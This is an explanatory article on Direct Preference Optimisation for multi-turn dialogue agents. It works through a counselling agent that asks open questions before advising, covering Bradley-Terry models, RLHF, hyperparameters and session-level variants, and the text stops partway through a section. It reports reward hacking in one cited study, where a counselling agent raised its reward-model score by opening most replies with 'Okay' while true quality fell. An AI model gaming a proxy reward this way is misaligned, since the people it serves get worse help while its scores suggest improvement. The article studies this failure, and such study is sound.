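# Direct Preference Optimisation for Steering Multi-Turn Dialogue Agents, and the Risk of Overfitting to Preference Data

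## What does it mean to steer a dialogue agent by training?

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) changes how a language model behaves by training it on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, then the most successful way of fitting chat assistants to people's preferences. Developers also use DPO on dialogue agents, which are language models that talk with a user over several turns, often toward a goal such as helping the user drink less.

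A developer can steer a dialogue agent with written instructions, which leave the model's parameters unchanged, or by training. Training changes the parameters, which changes how likely the agent is to give one response rather than another. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO all change these probabilities.

### The probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. To write a reply, the software draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. In a conversation the text so far consists of the history (the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and every earlier turn by either speaker) together with whatever part of the reply already exists. The probability of a whole reply is the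 product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the history, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ contains the tokens before position $t$. The policy $\pi$, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses given a history.

These products quickly become tiny. A reply of forty tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a trillion, and a longer reply can have a probability too small for a computer to store accurately. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The forty-token reply has a log-probability of about −27.7. If training raises that to −25.4, the reply has become ten times as probable, because the difference between two log-probabilities is the logarithm of the ratio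 between the probabilities. Long replies have lower log-probabilities than short ones because they have more terms to add up, so comparing two different replies by log-probability can mislead. Length does not distort the comparison when the same reply is scored under two versions of a model.

### A counselling agent that should ask before it advises

*CAMI* (2025), a paper on an automated counsellor, describes motivational interviewing as a client-centred technique for addressing ambivalence and helping people change habits such as binge drinking. A client might write to an agent designed for this technique, "My wife worries about my drinking, but it's only a few beers after work." The agent might reply, "You should keep alcohol out of the house on weekdays," or it might ask, "What do those beers do for you at the end of the day?"

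The second reply is an open question. The coding instructions in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) distinguish open questions, which invite the client to elaborate, from closed questions, which need only a yes, a no or a short fact. Under these instructions, counsellors should prefer open questions wherever possible. The developer in this example wants the agent to ask an open question before it gives advice.

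General-purpose models often do the reverse. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) sampled replies from three open models to clients who were arguing against change. An automatic judge classed between 24% and 60% of the replies, depending on the model, as confrontation, which meant pushing, lecturing or giving directive advice. The fault in the example therefore does occur in real models. But all three models are small by current standards, at seven or eight billion parameters, so the percentages are not evidence of how often the leading assistants do this.

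Suppose that training succeeds and the agent asks an open question after every client message. Each reply, read on its own, is better than the advice it replaced. But after six turns the client has answered six thoughtful questions, has twice asked what to do, and has received no suggestions. Someone who graded each reply without seeing the rest of the conversation would find nothing wrong.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, state formally that high rewards at each turn need not add up to a high reward for the conversation. They argue that the usual training, which rewards the immediate reply, makes models answer directly when a question would have served the user better. Yet when they merely instructed a model to be proactive, it sometimes asked for clarification it did not need, which also made the conversation worse. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating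 Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, give the simpler example of an agent that begins a reply with "Okay", which is harmless once but a problem when most of its replies begin that way. The experiments in *TurnWise* (2026), which compares single-turn and multi-turn performance, also suggest that multi-turn ability is a separate dimension that tests of single replies do not capture.

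### Learning from demonstrations

The most direct way to train the counselling agent is to show it good counselling. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect histories, each with a good reply, and adjust the model to make those replies more probable. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated reply:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

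The subscript $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) follows common usage in calling the demonstrated reply the "reference response". This is text that a person, an expert or a stronger model wrote as an example of the target behaviour. The reference model, by contrast, is a frozen copy of the language model that developers use to measure how far training has moved the policy. DPO always needs a reference model but does not require reference responses.

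SFT works well for teaching a format, a tone or the conventions of a field, but a demonstration contains no information about what to avoid. Although training makes the open question about the beers more probable, nothing in the loss marks the advice as worse or distinguishes it from the thousands of other replies missing from the dataset, some of which are good. *CAMI* objects on similar grounds to evaluations that compare an agent's turns with a single "ground truth" reply, since they rule out other high-quality replies.

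Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, used a public dataset of dialogues in which each history has a chosen and a rejected response, and fine-tuned a small model on the chosen responses only. The log-probability of the rejected responses also rose, and at times was higher than that of the chosen ones. Both kinds of response belong to the same domain, and training had moved the model toward the domain as a whole without penalising the rejected responses.

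Chen and colleagues found a related weakness in counselling. They fine-tuned one of their models on good replies alone, then had a judge model compare its answers with the original model's in 142 test conversations. The fine-tuned model was clearly worse at keeping the session directed at the client's goal, winning 35% of the comparisons, and about the same at respecting the client's autonomy, winning 52%.

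### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair supplies the missing contrast by giving two responses to the same history, one chosen and one rejected. In the example, the open question is the chosen response and the advice is the rejected one. Pairs are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, because a person can recognise the better of two replies without being able to write either. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes such data as a proxy, because nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from a reply, so developers train on people's choices.

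To learn from choices, a training method needs some assumption about how they arise. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response to a history has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

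The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts any number into a probability. If the open question and the advice have equal scores, people choose the question half of the time. A lead of one point raises this to 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%, but no finite lead raises it to 100%. Adding ten points to the score of every response to the same history does not change these probabilities, because the gaps between scores stay the same. The model also cannot represent circular preferences, in which people favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

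### Reward models and reinforcement learning from human feedback

A reward model is a neural network that estimates the hidden score. Developers usually take the fine-tuned language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. They then train it to give the chosen response $y_w$ a higher score than the rejected response $y_l$, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

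averaged over all pairs, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The result is an estimate, and a fallible one. Baldo and colleagues used a counselling reward model trained on about 30,000 samples derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. On test data its accuracy was 78%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts this estimate to work. As Rafailov and colleagues lay it out, the procedure usually has three phases: supervised fine-tuning, then the collection of preferences and the fitting of a reward model, then reinforcement learning. In the last phase the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. The quantity to maximise is

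$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own replies. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

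$$\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probability to every reply, and it grows as the policy puts more of its probability on replies that are unlikely under the reference model. The setting $\beta$ determines the penalty for each unit of divergence.

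A toy version of the counselling agent illustrates the trade-off. Suppose it can give only two replies, the open question with a reward of 1 and the advice with a reward of 0. Suppose also that the reference model asks the question 20% of the time and that $\beta$ is 0.5.

| How often the policy asks the question | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
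| 65% | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 1.54 | 0.22 |

The best policy asks the question about 65% of the time. Asking it 99% of the time earns more reward, but the penalty offsets nearly all of the gain. A smaller $\beta$ would raise the best rate.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. A reward model is accurate only for replies that resemble those it learned from, so its scores become unreliable when the policy strays far from them. The penalty also keeps the replies varied, whereas reward alone could drive the policy toward a single high-scoring answer.

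Baldo and colleagues observed both problems in their counselling agent. They trained it for 200 steps to raise the reward model's score for its next reply, and that score kept rising. Its performance on MindEval, a benchmark of multi-turn mental health conversations, rose to a peak of 3.69, then fell to an average of 3.39 over the last quarter of training. Scores from two other judge models also fell. Meanwhile, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Researchers use the term over-optimisation when true quality falls as training moves the policy further from its starting point.

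Two obvious fixes failed. In the first, the agent talked with a simulated patient for up to four turns, so that the reward model had access to the earlier replies and any repetition in them. In the second, the team retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs that targeted the agent's bad habits, but the agent developed mostly different ones. In both cases, the benchmark score again rose and then fell.

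DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry model, the reference model and $\beta$, but trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning phase.

### Overfitting, and whose responses the data contain

Overfitting means a model fits the particular examples in its dataset at the expense of the pattern its makers wanted it to learn. Suppose most of the chosen replies in the counselling data begin with "It sounds like" and most of the rejected ones with "You should". A model can separate the pairs almost perfectly by those openings alone, without learning when to ask and when to advise. Its loss on the training pairs will be low, and the fault will show only on examples that were kept out of training and differ enough from the training pairs. Chen and colleagues therefore divided their counselling conversations by topic, with no topic appearing in both the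 training set and the test set.

The source of the responses also matters. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy data come from anywhere else, such as a human counsellor, a stronger model or an old transcript. Chen and colleagues took off-policy bad replies from a separate model that played a flawed counsellor, and on-policy ones from the agent's own attempts. An agent's own bad replies are mistakes it actually makes, whereas a scripted one may be a mistake it would hardly ever make.

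On-policy responses also gradually become off-policy during training, because each step changes the policy that generated them. Baldo and colleagues discarded any sample more than eight steps behind the current policy. Basic DPO instead trains on a fixed set of pairs without replacing them, so even pairs the agent generated itself become off-policy.

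## How does DPO turn pairs of responses into a change in behaviour?

DPO starts from the quantity that RLHF maximises, the average reward minus the KL penalty. For any given reward, a formula gives the policy that maximises this quantity. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward for which a known policy is best. This let them train the policy with the loss that developers had used for reward models.

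### The best policy for a known reward

KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so for a single history $x$ the RLHF objective is one average over the policy's replies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and the three terms combine into one logarithm, with the reward inside it as an exponential. The task is then to minimise

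$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not normally add up to 1 over all possible replies. Their sum is the partition function,

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

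$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The expression to minimise is now $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

The formula multiplies each reply's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the toy counselling agent, the open question has a reward of 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, so its factor is $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, which raises its reference probability of 0.20 to 1.48. The advice has a reward of 0, so its value stays at 0.80. The two values add up to 2.28, which is the partition function. Dividing 1.48 by 2.28 gives the question a new probability of 65%, the best rate in the earlier table.

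A real agent has too many possible replies for this calculation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{200}$ possible replies of exactly forty tokens, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over replies of every length.

### How the partition function cancels

Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

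The last term is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every reply to a given history. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards, and the unknown term disappears in the subtraction:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big] - \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

In the toy example, the log-ratio terms are 0.59 for the question and −0.41 for the advice. Neither equals its true reward, but they differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do. The cancellation requires both replies to answer the same history, so it fails for two whole conversations in which the user said different things.

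DPO puts the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$. The resulting log-ratio term is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

A response has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model, and a negative one if training has made it less probable. The margin $m$ is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. The DPO loss, averaged over all pairs, is

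$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the score from a separate network. The reinforcement learning phase is unnecessary because $\pi_\theta$ is already the best policy for the implicit reward. When that reward is substituted into the formula for the best policy, the reference probabilities cancel and the partition function equals 1, which leaves $\pi_\theta$. This is why the original paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

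The software runs both responses through both models and adds up the log-probabilities of the response tokens, excluding the conversation history. This gives four totals per pair, and training generates no new text. Classic RLHF holds four models in memory at once, while DPO needs two, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

### What a training step does

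The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. For one pair, let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and $g_l$ that of the rejected response's. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \; \sigma(-m) \; \big[g_w - g_l\big]$$

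The step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, as the bracket shows. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability of the wrong ordering of the pair under the implicit rewards. It is close to 1 when these rewards strongly favour the rejected response and shrinks toward 0 as the margin $m$ grows, so pairs that the policy already separates well have little further effect. The factor $\beta$ scales the whole step. The reference model appears only in the weight, where it determines how far the policy must move on a pair before the weight becomes small.

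Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the chosen response is the open question about the beers, and the rejected one is the advice to keep alcohol out of the house.

| | Open question (chosen) | Advice (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability, trained policy | −37 | −45 |
| Change | +3 | −7 |
| Implicit reward | 0.3 | −0.7 |

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards and the margin are zero. The loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693, and the weight is 0.5. After training, the margin is 0.3 − (−0.7) = 1.0, and the loss has fallen to 0.313 and the weight to 0.27. Because $\beta$ is 0.1, this margin represents a large change in the policy: the question has become about 20 times more probable, and the advice about 1,100 times less probable.

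| Margin | Change in log-probability, chosen minus rejected, at $\beta$ = 0.1 | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight. When they asked the resulting model to summarise forum posts, it produced long strings of the word "when". A log-probability can fall without limit, and without the weight, a pair continues to change the policy just as strongly after the policy has learned it.

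A training step on one pair also changes the agent's replies to other clients, because the same parameters produce all of them. A few thousand pairs about drinking can therefore make an agent more likely to ask an open question when a client wants to stop smoking. But the loss doesn't include the reason one reply was better, so a step can also make incidental features of the chosen reply more likely.

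### What the equivalence with reward-model training assumes

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy under certain conditions. People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model, or its extension to rankings of more than two responses. Rafailov and colleagues' proof also requires the reference model to give every response a probability above zero. The policy must also be able to represent any distribution over responses, as if it had a separate adjustable number for every response to every history.

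No language model meets the last condition, since its parameters are far fewer than its possible replies. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give a small example in which this does harm. Three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter. Raising the parameter makes A more probable and B less probable. If most of the preference pairs compare A with C, DPO raises the parameter to fit them, which lowers the probability of B, the best response. The average reward ends up below its starting point, even with unlimited pairs and no labelling errors. According to their analysis, RLHF would avoid this because it fits the rewards separately before it changes the policy. The example proves that this failure is possible and that the outcome can depend on which responses the developers happened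 to compare. It does not show how often the failure happens, since a model with billions of parameters is much more flexible than this one-parameter policy.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also requires the best policy under RLHF to give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. It may not do so, because the best policy depends partly on the reference model's probabilities. In the worked example, the reference model puts the log-probability of the question 2 below that of the advice. If the true reward gap and $\beta$ were both 1, the best policy would still put it 1 below. DPO's loss falls whenever the policy raises the question's probability relative to the advice's, even if the advice remains more probable.

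The observation is correct, but the derivation still holds. The partition function cancels no matter which response the reference model favours, and the best policy under RLHF has the same leaning, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They do establish that a falling DPO loss does not prove that the agent now prefers the chosen response. They add that the policy can get stuck in this state, because the gradient weight shrinks as the policy approaches the point where both responses are equally probable. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a reference gap of 2, the weight at that point is still 0.45, so the policy would pass it easily. With a gap of 40, the weight would be 0.02, and the policy could get stuck.

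### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the most controlled, a small model completed film reviews and an automatic sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure reward and KL divergence exactly. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at any given divergence. It beat proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

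GPT-4 judged each method's summaries of Reddit posts against summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

The dialogue experiment used a public dataset from Anthropic with about 170,000 conversations between a person and an assistant. Each conversation ends in two replies, one of which a person preferred. The team fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred replies alone to get a reference model, and then applied DPO. For the test, they kept only conversations with a single exchange, generated a reply to each opening message and asked GPT-4 whether it was more helpful than the preferred reply in the dataset. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about behaviour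 over several turns.

DPO was the only computationally practical method that improved on the dataset's chosen replies. It did about as well as sampling 128 replies and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, which takes much more computation. The comparison with reinforcement learning was weaker here than in the summarisation task because the only PPO model tested, a publicly available one, never beat the base model. The 128-sample procedure therefore served as a rough stand-in for PPO.

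The paper gives its dialogue win rates only in a plot, but two later papers repeated the set-up and reported numbers. In *β-DPO* (2024), standard DPO won 51.5% of comparisons with the chosen replies at 2.8 billion parameters, 42.8% at 1.4 billion and 26.2% at 410 million. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) reports 48.5% for DPO at the largest size and 33.5% for the fine-tuned model it started from. DPO won 71.5% of direct comparisons with that model. Its replies were also less varied, with an entropy (a measure of variety) of 2.80, compared with 3.51 for the fine-tuned model.

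The improvement over supervised fine-tuning is therefore large, but the claim that DPO beat the dataset's own replies rests on win rates close to 50%. Those replies were also a low standard to beat. For the test question "what is 7 plus 2", the chosen reply was "11". DPO's model answered nine, then rambled about an invented arithmetic method. GPT-4 preferred the "11" and called it accurate. The team had checked GPT-4's verdicts against human ones only for summaries, where GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

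Developers did not adopt DPO immediately. According to *Lecture 6*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, they needed until about the fall of 2023 to find data and settings that worked. Two open models of that period, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, then prompted a wave of research.

### What beta controls

Rafailov and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, with almost no tuning. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* contains a formula that shows what the number does at the optimum:

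$$\frac{\pi_{\theta^*}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta^*}(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \times \left(\frac{p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{p(y_l \succ y_w \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The fully trained policy's odds of giving the chosen response rather than the rejected one equal the reference model's odds times $r^{1/\beta}$, where $r$ is people's odds of preferring the chosen response. Suppose 73% of people prefer the open question (odds of 2.7 to 1) and the reference model favours the advice by 4 to 1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the trained policy asks the question 65% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it asks the question more than 99.9% of the time, so this setting permits a very large change. If the data contain only one vote on each pair, the observed odds are infinite and $\beta$ sets no limit on the change.

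Published descriptions of $\beta$ seem to contradict one another. *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual description, that a higher $\beta$ makes the model more conservative. When its model edited molecules to improve their properties, a higher $\beta$ kept the edited molecules more similar to the originals and made the improvements smaller. But *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) associates a higher $\beta$ with "overly aggressive updates".

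Both effects follow from the gradient. A larger $\beta$ makes each early step larger, which is the aggressive effect. It also multiplies the margin, so the weight shrinks after a smaller change in the policy and training ends closer to the reference model, which is the conservative effect. If $\beta$ were lowered from 0.1 to 0.01 in the worked example, the same trained policy would have a margin of only 0.1 and a weight of 0.475, so training would continue to push almost as hard as at the start. Common optimisers, including the one Rafailov and colleagues used, divide each step by the recent size of the gradients, which removes much of the aggressive effect and leaves the conservative one.

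Experiments disagree about the best value of $\beta$. In *LSC-DPO* (2026), DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 test instructions, was 19.2% with $\beta$ at 0.01, 8.7% at 0.1 and 6.6% at 0.8. The paper's main experiments used 0.01, so the other settings may have suited that value best. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found that accuracy on legal data was best at 0.1, while 0.01 made the model lose some of its ability to follow instructions.

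How much the two replies in a pair differ in quality may explain part of the disagreement. *β-DPO* compared Anthropic's original pairs, in which the two replies are of similar quality, with pairs whose rejected reply came from a small fine-tuned model and was clearly worse. A low $\beta$ worked better on the similar pairs but hurt results on the clearly different ones, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

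### Learning rate, epochs and how to choose them

The learning rate sets the size of each change to the parameters. DPO needs a much lower rate than supervised fine-tuning. *How to align open LLMs in 2025 with DPO*, a practitioner's tutorial, recommends a rate 10 to 100 times smaller, and Rafailov and colleagues used $10^{-6}$. In the legal experiments, however, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ was too low to reach a good solution in three passes through the data, while $5 \times 10^{-5}$ caused sudden spikes in the gradient.

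Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning*, used a learning rate at least fifty times that of Rafailov and colleagues. DPO's loss starts at 0.693, but theirs was 4.95 after 500 steps and at one point jumped to 33.7. With their $\beta$ of 0.1, a loss of 33.7 on a single pair would mean the policy had moved toward the rejected response by 337 units of log-probability. They list the learning rate, the data and a hardware fault as possible causes. The loss eventually fell to 0.015, yet the trained model's answers to factual questions had less word overlap with good answers than the original model's.

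An epoch is one pass through all the pairs. Since the gradient weight never reaches zero, each extra epoch widens the margins on pairs the policy has already learned. Most recipes therefore stop early. *β-DPO* trained for one epoch and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) for two. In the legal experiments, three epochs were best, and a fourth lowered performance on held-out data by half a percentage point. In their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline late in training and asked whether it was over-optimisation.

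The most thorough study of these settings is *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* by Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026). They trained models of five sizes from one family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a grid of learning rates and values of $\beta$. At 4 billion parameters, the best combination would beat the worst in about 84% of direct comparisons. The worst combinations left the model worse than it was before DPO.

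Good settings did not carry over reliably between datasets or model sizes. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the combination that scored best after training on one preference dataset scored worst of the nine after training on another. The best combination for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was also the worst for the 4-billion one. Each combination was trained only once, so chance accounts for some of these reversals, but a developer cannot safely copy settings from a published recipe.

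The loss on held-out pairs was also a poor guide. Choosing the combination with the lowest loss never gave a near-optimal model, and at the smallest size it selected the one with the worst chat performance. The loss measures how well the policy separates responses somebody else wrote, but users see the responses the policy writes itself. Mahadik and colleagues recommend judging the model's own output on several chat benchmarks, with separate checks for lost abilities. This may not require a full training run for every combination, because the ranking after 20% to 30% of training was already a useful guide to the final ranking.

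## What changes when a whole conversation is compared?

Pairs of single responses can teach the counselling agent to ask before it advises. They are much less useful against a fault like asking six questions in a row, unless the dataset includes histories from late in a conversation in which advice is the chosen response. Several research groups have therefore trained on longer units, either whole sessions or segments of a few turns. This complicates the DPO derivation, because the partition function cancels only between responses to the same history.

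### Turns, sessions and segments

Suppose the agent has two sessions with a simulated client, both starting with the message about a few beers after work. In one, the agent asks a question, listens, and then suggests two dry days a week, which the client agrees to try. In the other, it keeps asking questions until the client leaves. A turn-level pair compares two responses at a single point in a conversation. A session-level pair compares the two whole conversations, and a segment-level pair compares only the part from where they diverge to a few turns later.

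Let $y_t$ be the agent's $t$-th response in a session and $x_t$ everything before it, including the client's replies. The change in the response's log-probability since the start of training is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x_t)$$

The superscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the better and the worse session. The loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$ for every unit, and only the margin $m$ differs. For a single response at position $e$, it is the ordinary DPO margin:

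$$m_{\text{turn}} = \beta\,(\delta_e^w - \delta_e^l)$$

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, introduced exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), which adds up the changes over all the agent's responses in each session, $T_w$ in the better one and $T_l$ in the worse:

$$m_{\text{ETO}} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \delta_t^w - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \delta_t^l$$

Direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO), from Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, gives each response a weight $\phi$ that shrinks as the session goes on:

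$$m_{\text{DMPO}} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \phi(t,T_w)\,\delta_t^w - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \phi(t,T_l)\,\delta_t^l$$

Segment-level DPO (SDPO), from Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, uses $n$ responses from each session, starting at position $e$:

$$m_{\text{SDPO}} = \beta \sum_{t=e}^{e+n-1} \big(\delta_t^w - \delta_t^l\big)$$

All these sums cover only the agent's responses. The client's messages are part of the histories but add no terms of their own, because the way a client answers a given message does not depend on the agent's parameters. The probability of that answer is the same under the policy and the reference model, so it cancels in the ratio. The software still has to mask the client's messages when it adds up log-probabilities, because a language model assigns a probability to any text, including the client's. Without masking, training would also push the agent to predict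 what clients say in successful sessions. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports that some earlier work had made this mistake and treated outside messages as text the model had written.

### What happens to the partition function

Song and colleagues treated a session as one very long response to the opening instruction. Each instruction then has a single partition function, which cancels as before. But the formula for the best policy multiplies the probability of every session by a factor that grows with the session's reward, and that probability includes the user's replies. Sessions with a cooperative user would therefore have to become more common even where the agent said the same thing. No agent can achieve this, because it controls only its own responses.

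The alternative is to apply the formula separately at each of the agent's turns, which gives every history its own partition function $Z(x_t)$. Once the two sessions diverge, their histories differ, and so do these terms. Shi and colleagues give this as the reason ordinary DPO does not carry over to several turns.

Xiong and colleagues showed that most of the terms cancel anyway. They worked backwards from the end of the session. Let $V(x_t)$ be the value of a history, meaning the expected final reward under the best policy minus the KL penalties still to come. It equals $\beta \log Z(x_t)$. Before the last turn, the worth of a response is the average of $V(x_{t+1})$ over the replies the user might give. Adding up the best policy's log-ratios $\delta_t^*$ over the session gives the final reward $R$ as

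$$R = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t^* + V(x_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big[V(x_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, y_t\big]\Big]$$

The first term is ETO's sum. The second depends only on the opening, so it cancels when comparing two sessions with the same opening. The third measures luck, or how much better the user's actual replies left the conversation than the average reply to the same responses would have.

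If the user's replies are completely predictable, the luck term is zero and ETO's margin is exact. This holds even when sessions differ in length, because we can treat a session that ends early as staying in its final state.

Xiong and colleagues call the resulting loss multi-turn DPO, or M-DPO. It is the same as ETO's loss, but the formula printed in their paper swaps the better and worse sessions, so minimising it as written would train the model toward the worse one. They used M-DPO to train models that solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, where the same code always produces the same output. When they sampled fresh pairs in each round of training, a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 46.1% to 51.2% on MATH, a set of difficult problems.

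### When the user answers unpredictably

A client is less predictable than a code interpreter. Suppose the agent asks the same first question in two sessions, and the client opens up in one and shuts down in the other, with both reactions equally likely. A session's final score is 0.9 if the client opens up and 0.1 if not, whatever the agent says next. The average value after the question is 0.5, so luck raised one score by 0.4 and lowered the other by 0.4, which accounts for the entire gap of 0.8. The best policy would leave the agent's next response unchanged in both sessions.

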